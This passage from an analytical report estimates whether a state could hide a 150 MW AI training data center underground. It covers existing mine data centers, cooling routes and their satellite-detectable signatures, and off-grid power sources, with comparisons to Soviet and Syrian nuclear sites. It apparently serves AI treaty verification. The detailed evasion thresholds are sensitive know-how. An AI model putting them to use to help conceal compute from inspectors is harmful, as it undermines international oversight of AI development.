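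At Lefdal, where the underground space already exists, a new customer typically waits about 12 months from signing a contract to using its equipment, according to BeBeez. Many open sites take at least as long, but a hidden site might lack Lefdal's access to a regional 132-kilovolt power line and to cooling water from a fjord 500 m deep.

The Lefdal Mine Datacenter also appears to have the largest published power capacity of any underground data center, although military operators publish very little. *3i Infrastructure Buys Majority Stake in Norway's Lefdal Mine Datacenter* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports 37 MW in operation in March 2026 and another 43 MW under construction for customers already signed. A few months earlier, BeBeez had described 80 MW as in use, but that is the sum of those two figures, so it probably refers to contracts. Capacity (2023) also gives 80 MW, but as the power available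 to the site after an upgrade from 20 MW.

The best estimate of the most power any underground data center has carried is therefore 37 MW, and that is an upper bound. At the 60 to 80 percent of capacity that Epoch AI finds typical, the actual load would be 22 to 30 MW. Boyers is smaller. Iron Mountain described its 15 MW in 2021 as total potential capacity, and it publicly announced a lease of 2.4 MW to a large software company. No publicly known underground data center has come close to the example site's 150 MW.

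This may not be true for long. Epoch AI estimates that an open data center elsewhere in Norway fits 51,000 H100-equivalents into 42 MW of computing equipment. If Lefdal filled its halls with similar hardware, the 37 MW in operation could run about 45,000, and the planned 80 MW could run about 97,000. An ordinary company's mine would then have room for almost the whole example site on just one of its six levels. Lefdal took nine years from its opening in 2017 to reach 37 MW, probably because customers arrived slowly, since it had plenty of empty halls throughout.

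3i Infrastructure agreed to pay €300 million for a majority stake in Lefdal. The price reflects the business's contracts and room to grow, so it is a poor guide to what the conversion cost. It does suggest that ordinary companies also value existing mines with good power, so a state may find that its best ones are already in use.

Interest in small underground sites is growing for military reasons, and Miller links it to drone strikes on several Amazon data centers. ServerNews reports that the American companies Traysar and Armada plan to place modular AI data centers underground using a truck-mounted drilling rig, but they have not yet done so. Armada's largest module is 10 MW, so the example site would need about 15.

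### What depth adds

CEDD found that underground facilities generally cost more to run than surface ones, partly because of ventilation and lighting, but it doesn't give a percentage. If running costs other than electricity were twice those at the open site, that would add about $50 million a year, a little over 1 percent of the construction cost.

CEDD also reports that caverns typically need 50 to 80 percent less energy for heating and cooling than surface buildings, because the rock insulates them. That helps an archive, but in a data center the insulation traps the heat that the chips give off. Boyers cools its modest load with a 35-acre underground reservoir, according to the Better Buildings Solution Center's *Iron Mountain Data Centers*. Few mines have such a reservoir, and cooling 150 MW would take something much larger.

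Groundwater seeps through cracks into any cavern below the water table, and Lefdal is 60 m below sea level. Builders inject grout into the cracks and add a waterproof membrane behind the lining. Pumps remove the water that still gets through, which collects in a sump, and they have to keep running even when the computers are off.

Batteries and oil-filled transformers can both burn, and fire is more dangerous underground because smoke and people have few ways out. Underground sites tend to have fewer entrances, according to TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers*. CEDD lists strict fire and ventilation requirements among the reasons earlier cavern projects in Hong Kong never went ahead. A secretive government could ignore such rules, but it would risk some of its scarcest engineers, along with chips that it might not be able to replace under an agreement that tracks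 new ones.

All of the data center's equipment has to come in through the tunnel, so the largest single item determines how wide the tunnel must be and how sharply it can bend. Those items are getting larger as manufacturers deliver more equipment in one piece. Lefdal's chief commercial officer, Mats Andersson, told Data Center Dynamics (in an article republished by BeBeez) that within three to four years he expects racks on skids 3 m wide, 6 m long and 3 m high that weigh about 16 tonnes. Lefdal is already planning wider doors and stronger floors for them. Large transformers are heavier still. A state that sized its tunnels for today's racks might not be able to fit the next generation, and expanding an underground site is often not feasible unless its designers planned for it, according to TechTarget.

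The rock also affects the layout. CEDD's *Long-term Strategy for Cavern Development* notes that planners can use only part of an area for caverns because they have to leave pillars of rock between halls for support. Training, however, needs thousands of chips close together. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the reach of the usual optical cables between racks and the first layer of switches at about 50 m. A designer can keep each group of racks in one hall and connect the halls with longer links, so the pillars add cost and complexity but don't prevent training.

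A cavern is easy to maintain compared with other unusual sites for a data center. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They concluded that the constant need to reseat cables and replace failed parts by hand would be a severe obstacle there, and that underground sites would be substantially easier to maintain. After passing the entrance and 700 m of tunnel, a technician in a mine can walk up to a broken server much as in any other data center.

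## Where can the heat go if no cooling plant may be seen?

Chips do no mechanical work, so almost all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. The 150 MW site would give off about as much heat as 75,000 two-kilowatt room heaters, and a private power plant would add more. If the cooling stopped while the chips kept working, the air in a 300,000 m³ cavern would warm by about 25 °C a minute, assuming the machines and walls absorbed none of the heat.

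At an ordinary site, air or water carries heat from the chips to a loop of pipes, which takes it outdoors. There, either an air-cooled chiller (a large refrigeration unit) blows the heat away with fans, or a cooling tower evaporates some of the water to cool the rest. Both need plenty of open air, so companies put them on the roof or beside the building.

Analysts therefore look for cooling equipment. Epoch AI treats it as one of three features that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory, along with backup generators and an electrical substation. Its researchers count the cooling units in a satellite image and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that roughly how much power the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and calculated a capacity of 210 MW, almost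 exactly what the permit implied. At that rate, five such towers would cool the example site. The method doesn't work as well for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as chips use more power in less space.

Intelligence analysts studied cooling long before AI. According to the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, one analyst wanted U-2 photographs of Soviet atomic plants partly because they would show how much cooling water the plants used. In the CIA's *Somewhere in Siberia*, the number of cooling towers at a Soviet reactor site mattered enough that analysts compared visitors' recollections, which ranged from two to five towers.

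Old uranium-enrichment plants closely resemble data centers because they drew a lot of electricity and turned more than 90 percent of it into heat. *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) examines whether satellite images could show if such plants were running. At Portsmouth, Ohio, which typically drew about 1,000 MW, the Landsat-5 satellite recorded warm roofs and plumes of vapor from the cooling towers. The plant at Lanzhou, China, drew an estimated 86 MW, closer to the power of the example site. Landsat-5 did not detect its roof in 1989, either because the plant was idle or because the building was too narrow for the satellite's 120 m pixels. Its 16 cooling towers were easy to see in a sharper image from 2000, and the lack of vapor above them suggested that the plant had stopped.

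### The heat balance

One equation gives the amount of air or water needed to carry heat away:

> heat = mass flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

Water's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by 1 °C, is about 4,186 joules. If the cooling water warms by 10 °C as it passes through the site, removing 150 million watts of heat takes 150,000,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10), or about 3,600 kg of water a second. That is 3.6 m³ a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every 12 minutes.

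Evaporation needs far less water, because turning a kilogram of water into vapor absorbs about 2.45 million joules. Evaporating about 61 kg a second would carry away all the heat. This uses 5,300 m³ a day, roughly the water supply of a town of 26,000 people. The site must still release the vapor, which condenses into a visible plume in most weather. Zhang and von Hippel found that mixing in drier air would eliminate the plume, but the tower would lose much of its cooling capacity unless the local air was very dry.

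A cubic meter of air holds about 1/3,500 as much heat as a cubic meter of water, so removing 150 MW with air that warms by 15 °C would take 8,300 m³ of air a second. At 10 m a second, already a strong wind, that much air needs 830 m² of openings. The access tunnels assumed earlier each have a cross-section of 80 m², so the site would need more than ten for the outgoing air and as many again for the incoming air.

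The table applies the same balance to other places where the heat could go. The pond area comes from Zhang and von Hippel, and the sea warming from Teague and colleagues. The other figures are calculated using the assumptions explained below.

| Where the heat goes | What 150 MW would take | Temperature change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside air | 8,300 m³ of air a second | 15 °C at the vents |
| Evaporation | 5,300 m³ of water a day | A plume of warm vapor |
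| Solid rock | 107 million m³ for one year's heat | 20 °C |
| Underground pool | A pool of 600,000 m³ | 5 °C every day |
| Aquifer | 103,000 m³ of groundwater a day | 30 °C, over a zone 1.3 km wide after a year |
| Cooling pond | 0.3 to 1.2 km² of open water | 5 to 15 °C |
| River carrying 100 m³ a second | 3.6 percent of the flow | 0.4 °C after full mixing |
| River carrying 3,000 m³ a second | 0.1 percent of the flow | 0.01 °C after full mixing |
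| Sea, with the chips on the seabed | Water moving past the site | 0.7 to 2.4 °C in calm water, under 0.3 °C in most currents |
| Sewage from 1 million people | The entire flow | 15 °C |
| District heating | About 130,000 homes | None outdoors |

### Rock and water underground

The rock of the mountain around the site could hold the heat, but heat spreads through rock far too slowly to be stored there as fast as the computers produce it.

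In a year, the site would give off 4.7 × 10¹⁵ joules. Warming one cubic meter of limestone by 1 °C takes about 2.2 million joules, based on the thermal properties listed in *Potential Signatures and the Means of Detecting a Hypothetical Ground Source Cooled Nuclear Reactor* (Kim, Jungwirth and colleagues, 2016). A year's heat would therefore warm 107 million m³ of limestone by 20 °C. That is a cube about 475 m on each side, with at least 180 times the volume of the caverns.

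The distance heat travels by conduction is roughly the square root of the product of time and the rock's thermal diffusivity, which measures how fast temperature changes spread. In limestone, heat travels about 6 m in a year. If the cavern walls stayed 20 °C warmer than the rock, each square meter would absorb about 10 watts on average over the first year. Halls 20 m wide and 10 m high with a volume of 300,000 m³ have about 90,000 m² of walls, floor and roof, so they would absorb 0.9 MW, or less than 1 percent of the heat.

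A builder could spread the heat into the rock by drilling boreholes and pumping warm water through them. Ground-source heat pumps typically exchange about 50 watts per meter of hole, which is optimistic for a continuous load. At that rate the site would need 3,000 km of boreholes. If each rig drills 120 m a day, 50 rigs would take about 500 days to drill them. The rock would hide the heat well, because warmth from a cavern 200 m down would take most of a thousand years to reach the surface by conduction.

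Underground pools heat up even sooner. If the 35-acre reservoir in the mine at Boyers were 3 m deep, 150 MW of heat would warm it by 20 °C in less than three days. Absorbing that heat for 100 days with the same temperature rise would take 15 million m³ of water.

An aquifer, a layer of rock or gravel through which groundwater flows, is more promising. Kim and colleagues examined whether a state could cool a small reactor by pumping groundwater out of one well and returning it, hotter, through another. To keep the hot water from reaching the first well, the wells must be at least 2V ÷ (πbKI) apart, where V is the volume of water pumped per second, b is the thickness of the aquifer, K is how easily water passes through it, and I is the slope that drives the natural flow. For a 30 MW reactor cooled by a typical aquifer, with the water warming by 70 °C, they calculated a minimum distance of 6.5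 km.

Chips can't heat the water that much. If groundwater enters at 20 °C and leaves at 50 °C, the example site needs 103,000 m³ a day, about 12 times as much as that reactor, and the formula gives a distance of more than 75 km. The natural flow of a typical aquifer is therefore too slow to carry the heat away. But the formula describes a site that runs indefinitely, and a state may want only one or two training runs. In a limestone layer 50 m thick, a year's heat would warm a zone about 1.3 km across, so an aquifer could store the heat of a single run. The state might then have to wait or drill elsewhere.

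This makes an aquifer the best option for a site without surface water, but nobody seems to have tried it for a load near this size. Kim and colleagues say their own scheme may be unprecedented. They expect injection wells to clog and need frequent maintenance. They also list signs that could give the site away, including wellheads, ground movement, small earthquakes and changes in groundwater chemistry, though these may be faint and may appear only after the site has run for some time. Pumping would also take more power in an aquifer that lets little water through. Their 30 MW reactor would need a few megawatts for pumping there, so the example site would need tens of megawatts.

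### Rivers, lakes and the sea

Surface water is the cheapest place to put the heat, and the temperature change depends mainly on the flow. The example site would warm a river carrying 65 m³ a second, about the average for the Thames above London, by 0.55 °C if the heat mixed evenly. Zhang and von Hippel took 0.2 °C as the smallest difference that ASTER, the most sensitive thermal instrument they considered, could detect. To stay below that threshold, the site would need a river carrying at least 180 m³ a second.

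Mixing the discharge fully into the river is difficult. Near the outlet, it would still be 10 °C warmer than the river, and in a cold winter it would keep a patch free of ice. Zhang and von Hippel thought that an operator could, at least in theory, spread the discharge enough to avoid a detectable patch, so the thermal signal is not reliable evidence either way.

A lake or cooling pond is easier to detect because the heat stays in the water until it escapes through the surface. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that a pond needs about 3.7 km² per gigawatt of heat, and engineering handbooks give 2 to 8 km². The example site would need roughly half a square kilometer of warm water.

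A site that is well hidden when it opens can become visible later without any change on the ground. When the Soviet Union planned its first plutonium complex, at Mayak in the Urals, the physicist Igor Kurchatov advised building it beside a lake. According to Kim and colleagues, he argued that cooling towers would produce large quantities of steam, especially in winter, and give away the site. His advice was sensible in the 1940s, but in 1987 the Landsat-5 satellite recorded a plume in the lake up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the water.

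The sea can absorb far more heat. Teague and colleagues calculated that 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed would warm the water above them by about 0.7 °C in calm water, or 2.4 °C in summer, when a warm layer near the surface keeps the heat from mixing down. Sea temperatures naturally vary by 0.3 to 0.5 °C, and even a 200 MW site would stay within that range if the current moved faster than 0.17 m a second, as most coastal currents do. Satellites have tracked the warm plume from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 km, but that plant releases its water at the surface from one point and has about 40 times the power of the example site.

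An underground site on the coast would probably release its water through an outlet on the shore, so its plume would be easier to see than the plumes Teague and colleagues estimate for scattered pods. Cooling the site would be straightforward, since the Lefdal data center already uses fjord water.

### Krasnoyarsk-26

The closest precedent for hiding a large source of heat underground is Krasnoyarsk-26, a secret Soviet complex that made plutonium for nuclear weapons beside the Yenisei in Siberia, one of the world's largest rivers. IPPNW (2023), an international association of physicians against nuclear war, describes a city of more than 100,000 people and an industrial complex largely built 200 m underground. Bellona (2001), a Norwegian environmental organization, puts the reactors and the plant that processed their fuel 250 to 300 m underground.

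Zhang and von Hippel list three reactors, which started in 1958, 1961 and 1964. Each produced up to 2 GW of heat, so together they gave off up to 40 times as much as the example site. The first two passed river water through the reactor and returned it to the river. The third kept its reactor water in a closed loop and used river water only to cool the loop, much as a data center would.

The Yenisei was big enough to absorb this heat, though perhaps not to hide it from a modern satellite. Zhang and von Hippel suggested that with perfect mixing, the river might keep the warming below what ASTER could detect. By their method, this would take a flow of about 7,200 m³ a second. The river's average flow there is roughly 3,000 m³ a second, and at that rate 6 GW would warm it by almost 0.5 °C. The example site would warm it by about 0.01 °C, which no satellite could detect after mixing.

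American intelligence learned about the complex in other ways. The CIA had a report from someone who had worked at the construction site. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, has published it. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970), a secret American report that used another name for the place, identifies the town, its railways and its security fences, and traces two power lines to the "underground area" and steam pipes to tunnels in the hillside. The analysts also measured the buildings of a walled industrial zone near the town and studied the railway cars outside, but they could not work out what the zone produced.

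The United States knew where the complex was and that it was nuclear, but it could not see everything that happened there. The town, the railway and the power lines had already revealed the site, so nobody had to detect its heat to find it. A data center would also need power, but it needs a few hundred workers at most, so it would not need a new city. Bellona reports that two of the reactors discharged cooling water directly into the Yenisei until 1992, and researchers have since found radioactive material in the sediment. A data center that discharged clean warm water would not leave that evidence in the river.

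The precedent shows that engineers using 1950s technology could cool a load much larger than 150 MW deep inside a mountain. But the method depended on the site. Without a river like the Yenisei, the Soviet Union would have needed cooling towers, which it built for most of its reactors at Tomsk-7.

### Sewers and heating networks

The heat could also go into a city's sewers. At 200 liters per person per day, a city of one million would produce 2.3 m³ of sewage a second, and 150 MW of heat would warm it by about 15 °C. Treatment plant operators would notice, because the bacteria that clean the water are sensitive to temperature. Keeping the rise to 2 °C would take the sewage of almost eight million people.

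District heating, in which a central plant sends hot water or steam to many buildings, could use the heat. Krasnoyarsk-26's third reactor was still supplying heat and electricity to the town when Zhang and von Hippel wrote in 2000. The example site would give off enough heat each year for about 130,000 homes using 10 megawatt-hours each. But homes need little heat in summer. If hot water accounts for a fifth of their use, those homes would absorb only about 30 MW in warm months, and the other 120 MW would need another outlet. To use all of the heat year-round, the network would have to serve about 650,000 homes.

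Many older heating networks also run at 80 °C or more, while water from chips leaves at 50 to 60 °C. Heat pumps could raise the temperature, but they would use about 50 MW of electricity. The city's usual heating plants would burn about 600 tonnes less coal a day, and a party that tracks fuel deliveries could notice the difference. The network's workers would also have to know about the new heat source, or at least not ask about it.

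### What worse cooling costs in computing

Poor cooling costs a hidden site computing by raising its PUE or by leaving the chips too hot to run at full speed.

The example site's PUE of 1.5 is already fairly high. Epoch AI cites an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more and 1.09 for Google's in 2025. For peak use, it assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

A hidden site with cold water could have a PUE below 1.5. If it pumped 3.6 m³ a second through a pair of pipes 1.5 m wide to a river 10 km away, overcoming friction would take about 1.6 MW, and lifting the water 50 m without recovering any energy on the way back would take another 2.3 MW. If the electrical equipment and lighting used 8 MW, the PUE would be about 1.1. Microsoft's Project Natick, an experimental data center on the seabed, used only 3 percent of its power for cooling, according to Teague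 and colleagues. At $3 million to $5 million per kilometer of pipe, the pipes would cost perhaps $60 million to $100 million, which would add 2 to 3 percent to the price of the open site.

Without cold water, the site would need chillers, which use more electricity when they release heat into something warmer. A chiller typically uses one unit of electricity to move six units of heat into water at 25 °C, but about one unit for every three at 50 °C. For 100 MW of computers, the difference is 17 MW. Moving 8,300 m³ of air a second through long tunnels could add about 12 MW for fans, and pumping from a poor aquifer could add tens of megawatts.

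| PUE | What might cause it | Power needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents | Chips that 150 MW can run | Time to do 100 days' training on 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Cold river or sea water | 110 MW | All, with 40 MW spare | 100 days |
| 1.5 | Ordinary chillers, the assumption for the example site | 150 MW | All | 100 days |
| 1.7 | Chillers that reject heat into warm water | 170 MW | 88,000 | 113 days |
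| 2.0 | Chillers with long air tunnels or heavy pumping as well | 200 MW | 75,000 | 133 days |

The extra electricity needed to go from a PUE of 1.5 to 2.0 would cost $37 million a year at American industrial prices, or about 1 percent of the price of the open site. The lost computing matters only if the state can't supply more than 150 MW without attracting attention.

Even then, the state might not lose a quarter of its computing. Chips are less efficient at full speed, so running all of them slightly slower usually gets more work out of the same power than turning some off. With 75 MW for 100,000 H100s, each chip would get about 450 watts instead of 700, if the rest of the equipment used as much as before. Training would probably slow by 10 to 20 percent, depending on the model and the software.

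Chips also slow down automatically when they get too hot, which for an H100 is around 85 °C, so a site that can't cool them enough loses computing capacity. Uneven cooling hurts training more than most other work, because thousands of chips have to finish each step together and the slowest one holds up the rest. If one hall ran 10 percent slower than the others, the whole run could slow by almost 10 percent. Hotter chips also leak more current, which may add a few percent to their power use.

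### Warm-water cooling

Newer chips weaken much of this argument because they don't need cold water. Liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and removes heat so well that it can start out warm. The SuperMUC supercomputer near Munich has used water at up to about 45 °C since 2012. The Frontier supercomputer in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, uses water at about 32 °C and has a reported PUE of about 1.03. Jensen Huang said in January 2026 that Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems could use water at 45 °C, so data centers would not need chillers for them.

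At those temperatures, a radiator with fans can cool the water in almost any climate. With a PUE of 1.1, the example site would give off only 110 MW. The air could also warm by 30 °C instead of 15 °C, so the site would need about 3,000 m³ of air a second instead of 8,300. That flow would still need about four tunnels of 80 m² in each direction, and the warm air would have to come out of the mountain. Warm-water cooling removes the chillers and most of the energy penalty, but a site with no river, sea or aquifer would still need very large vents.

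The technique also depends on which chips the state has. Most H100 servers are air-cooled and need air no warmer than about 30 °C, so a state that had set them aside before an agreement would have to refit them with cold plates or keep its chillers. Nvidia's GB200 racks send roughly 85 percent of their heat into liquid, which would leave about 15 MW in the halls' air. Vera Rubin racks are fully liquid-cooled, but a state would have trouble buying them in secret if an agreement tracked new chips from the factory.

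## Can a hidden site make its own electricity?

A state that keeps its hidden site off the public grid has to generate the power itself. American companies now generate their own power at a few large AI data centers, and their projects provide recent prices and delivery times for most of the equipment.

*The sprint* (2026), by the Dutch bank Rabobank's research arm, RaboResearch, estimates that on-site gas power costs American data centers 10 to 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 9 to 9.5 cents from the grid. At an average draw of 120 MW, the example site would use about 1.05 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Generating that on site would cost $105 million to $173 million a year, at most about $80 million more than buying it from the grid.

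RaboResearch's estimate already includes the cost of the power plant, spread over ten years. A state that ran its site for only a year or two would still pay for the whole plant, so the price of the equipment would matter more than the price per kilowatt-hour. An off-grid plant also needs spare machines, because some are always down for maintenance. RaboResearch assumes 40 to 65 percent extra capacity, so a 150 MW site would need a plant of 210 to 250 MW.

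| Way of supplying 150 MW | Capital cost | Cost per kWh | Time from order to power | Fuel | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engines | $360–500 million | 10–16.5 cents | 1–2 years | 650 tonnes of gas a day | A few hectares |
| Small gas turbines | $420–740 million | 10–16.5 cents or more | 1–3 years | 650 tonnes of gas a day or more | A few hectares |
| Diesel engines | $360–500 million | 21–23 cents | 1–2 years | 750 tonnes of diesel a day | A few hectares, plus tanks |
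| Small reactor | $1.6–2.2 billion | 21–28 cents | 5–12 years | 4 tonnes of enriched uranium a year | A few hectares |
| Hydropower | $300–450 million | 4–6 cents | 5–10 years | None | A river, usually with a reservoir |
| Solar with batteries | $1.5–1.8 billion | 19–23 cents | 1.5–3 years | None | 12 km² |

The estimates in the last four rows are rougher than those in the first two. Their costs per kilowatt-hour spread the capital over ten years at 6 percent interest and leave out staff, maintenance and the reactor's fuel. They also assume that diesel engines cost the same as gas engines, diesel costs $800 a tonne, and hydropower costs $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt of capacity.

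### Gas engines and turbines

Gas engines work like very large truck engines and produce between 0.5 and 20 MW each, so the example site could use about a hundred small ones or a dozen large ones. RaboResearch puts their price at $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt and the wait for them at 12 to 24 months. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, cost more, at $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, but may arrive sooner. Oracle says they can take as little as 90 days, though the energy data firm Enverus puts the usual wait for engines, small turbines and fuel cells at 18 to 24 months.

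*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that an off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, a plant for the example site's 100 MW of computers would cost $500 million, which is at the top of the range for engines. The estimate is for gigawatt-scale campuses, and a smaller plant may cost more per megawatt.

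The long waits for gas turbines mostly affect much bigger sites. GE Vernova is already selling delivery slots for 2030 to 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*, but a single heavy-duty turbine produces about 400 MW, far more than the example site needs. Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months, according to Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. Noble also wrote that average turbine prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months.

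The closest publicly known match to the example site is a Vantage data center in Sterling, Virginia. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* lists it with 132 MW of its own generation. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that it has run entirely on eight small gas turbines since September 2025 and that neighbors compare the noise to jet engines.

AI training is hard for a small power plant to supply because thousands of chips start and stop work together. Holbrook and colleagues report that demand at Colossus 1 jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI responded by installing 150 MW of batteries. *Terrestrial Power-Asset Capital Cost*, an unsigned compilation, lists a price of $334 per kilowatt-hour for four-hour batteries and attributes it to America's National Renewable Energy Laboratory. At that price, one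 hour of storage for the example site would cost $50 million.

Off-grid sites also fail more often than sites on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the Stargate site at Abilene went offline for days at a time because of trouble with power and cooling equipment. It also describes a Virginia site, probably Vantage's, that lost its turbines for 24 hours and ran on backup diesel generators. Holbrook and colleagues say some projects plan for 99 or 99.9 percent uptime while off the grid. At 99 percent, a 100-day training run would lose one day, plus any work done since the last saved copy of the model. Wear matters even less for a single run, because a Caterpillar engine needs its first large overhaul after about 20,000 hours and 100 days is only 2,400 hours.

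### The fuel

A plant that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity needs 375 MW of fuel to produce 150 MW:

> fuel power = electrical power ÷ efficiency = 150 MW ÷ 0.40 = 375 MW

Over a day this comes to 32.4 trillion joules. Natural gas releases about 50 million joules per kilogram and diesel about 43 million, so the plant would burn about 650 tonnes of gas or 750 tonnes of diesel a day. At the site's average draw of 120 MW, it would burn a fifth less.

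A 150 MW site would burn about 900,000 m³ of gas a day, measured at normal pressure. Holbrook and colleagues mention a Texas project with a similar rate. Its contract for 150 million cubic feet a day can run about 750 MW of engines, which is about 850,000 m³ a day for 150 MW. That much gas has to come through a pipeline. One Texas developer has budgeted $120 million for a 50 km extension, so a remote site's pipeline could cost a third as much as its engines.

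Pipelines also cause delays. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected the pipeline meant to supply Project Jupiter, a 2.5 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI, which Axios reports could contribute to a delay of years. A government building in secret could overrule such an official, but it would still have to dig a trench across the country. A site beside an existing gas field would avoid most of that.

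Diesel is easier to move than gas, but the site would need about 900 m³ a day, or 30 road tankers. At $800 a tonne, the diesel would cost $600,000 a day, more than four times as much as gas at the American prices RaboResearch uses. Fuel for one 100-day run would cost about $60 million and fill 90,000 m³ of tanks, or 15 to 30 percent of the volume of the computer caverns.

A large country could hide the use of 750 tonnes of fuel a day within its ordinary supply, but a small or sanctioned one might not be able to. The UN Security Council caps North Korea's imports of refined oil products at 500,000 barrels a year, or about 65,000 tonnes. The example site would burn that much in less than three months.

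### Putting the power plant underground

All 375 MW of the fuel's energy becomes heat, two and a half times the 150 MW that the computers and their cooling equipment give off. The generators release the other 225 MW. In a typical gas engine, about 33 percent of the fuel's energy leaves in the exhaust, 24 percent in the cooling water and 3 percent as heat from the casing. For the example site, that is 124 MW in the exhaust, 90 MW in the water and 11 MW in the air of the engine hall.

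A river or sea used for cooling now has to absorb about 240 MW of heat instead of 150 MW. If the water warms by 10 °C, the required flow grows from 3.6 to 5.7 m³ per second. Gas turbines add little heat to the water because nearly all their waste heat goes into the exhaust, but they produce a much hotter and larger stream of gas.

Engines also need air. Burning 650 tonnes of gas a day takes at least about 130 kg of air a second, and gas engines use roughly twice that, or about 210 m³ a second. If the air moves at 10 m a second, it needs an opening of 21 m². The exhaust comes out at around 400 °C and takes up more than twice the volume, so it would need a shaft about 5.5 m wide even at 20 m a second. Turbines use about 60 percent more air than engines. These openings are small compared with the 830 m² needed to cool the computers with air, and one of the 80 m² access tunnels assumed earlier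 could carry all the combustion air.

The engine hall might need 50,000 to 100,000 m³ of extra cavern, which would cost $30 million to $90 million at the adjusted Hong Kong prices. Exhaust leaking into the halls could kill the staff, so the plant would also need gas-tight ducts, alarms and its own ventilation. Builders have a lot of experience with underground hydropower stations, which have no exhaust, but hardly any with 200 MW of engines inside a mountain.

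### Reactors

A reactor needs no daily fuel deliveries or exhaust shaft. A plant producing 150 MW of electricity would use about 4 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, and a state could store several years' supply in one room. The reactor would give off more heat than an engine plant, because small reactors turn about a third of their heat into electricity. The total would be about 450 MW, nearly all of it in cooling water.

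Scher and Thiergart write that covertly supplying hundreds of megawatts from naval reactors "seems feasible". They note that the United States has at least 100 of these reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts. But most of a submarine reactor's power normally drives the propeller, so a state would have to connect the reactor to new generators. It would probably need several submarine reactors, or one from an aircraft carrier, to supply 150 MW. The state would also have to give up warships or build extra reactors on production lines that its rivals watch closely. Only six countries operate nuclear submarines, and all of them have nuclear weapons.

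Small power reactors on land have been slow and expensive. The dates and outputs below are the ones usually given for each project.

| Reactor | Output | Construction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akademik Lomonosov, Russia (on a barge) | 70 MW from two reactors | 2007 to 2019 | 12 years |
| HTR-PM, Shidao Bay, China | 210 MW from two reactors | 2012 to 2021 | 9 years |
| Linglong One, Changjiang, China | 125 MW | 2021 to 2026 (planned) | 5 years |
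| BWRX-300, Darlington, Canada | 300 MW | 2025 to 2030 (planned) | 5 years |

By 2015, cost estimates for Russia's floating nuclear plant, Akademik Lomonosov, had reached about $740 million, or $10,600 per kilowatt. Ontario approved C$6.1 billion, or roughly US$14,700 per kilowatt, for the first small reactor at Darlington, excluding work it will share with later reactors. At those prices, 150 MW would cost $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion, around half the cost of the whole open site. RaboResearch expects the United States to have less than 2 GW of small reactors before 2033.

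For most countries, a secret reactor would also break nuclear rules that are older and stricter than an AI agreement. Every member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China must declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let inspectors check it. Nearly all of these states have also agreed to tell the agency about a new reactor as soon as they decide to build it. A state hiding a reactor would therefore also have to hide its fuel and perhaps an enrichment plant. The standard IAEA agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection for some military uses, such as submarine propulsion, but the state must arrange this with the agency first.

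Syria built an undeclared reactor at Al Kibar, and Israel bombed it in 2007 before it started operating. The IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations in 2011. A state that secretly built a reactor only to power a data center would risk the same response, because other states would probably assume the reactor was for weapons.

The five recognized nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only voluntarily, so an undeclared reactor would not break the same duties as it would in other states. They could also draw on existing reactor designs and crews. Their main obstacles are the years needed to build the reactor and the heat it gives off.

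### Rivers and sunlight

Hydropower is the cheapest option per kilowatt-hour, and it also solves the cooling problem. About 57 m³ of water a second falling 300 m can generate 150 MW. The same water could carry away the computers' heat and would warm by about 0.7 °C, as much as it would have flowing down its natural riverbed. Hydropower is the only source on the list that adds no heat to the surroundings.

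A new dam or diversion tunnel takes years to build and changes the river in ways that are easily visible in satellite images. Drawing power from an existing station would avoid the construction, and 150 MW is less than 1 percent of Baihetan's 16 GW. But grid operators plan around what each station produces, so some of them would have to know why part of the output never arrived. A country with only a few stations would find the gap much harder to explain.

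Solar power is the least suitable source for a hidden site because the panels have to be outdoors. In a sunny desert, panels produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so supplying 150 MW around the clock takes about 600 MW of panels. At RaboResearch's prices, these cost $690 million to $960 million, and they cover about 12 km². Storing enough electricity for a 16-hour night takes 2,400 megawatt-hours of batteries, which cost another $800 million at $334 per kilowatt-hour. The compilation that gives the battery price also lists a much lower cost for solar with storage, 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which it attributes to BloombergNEF. But such projects usually store only a few hours' output and rely on the grid for the rest.

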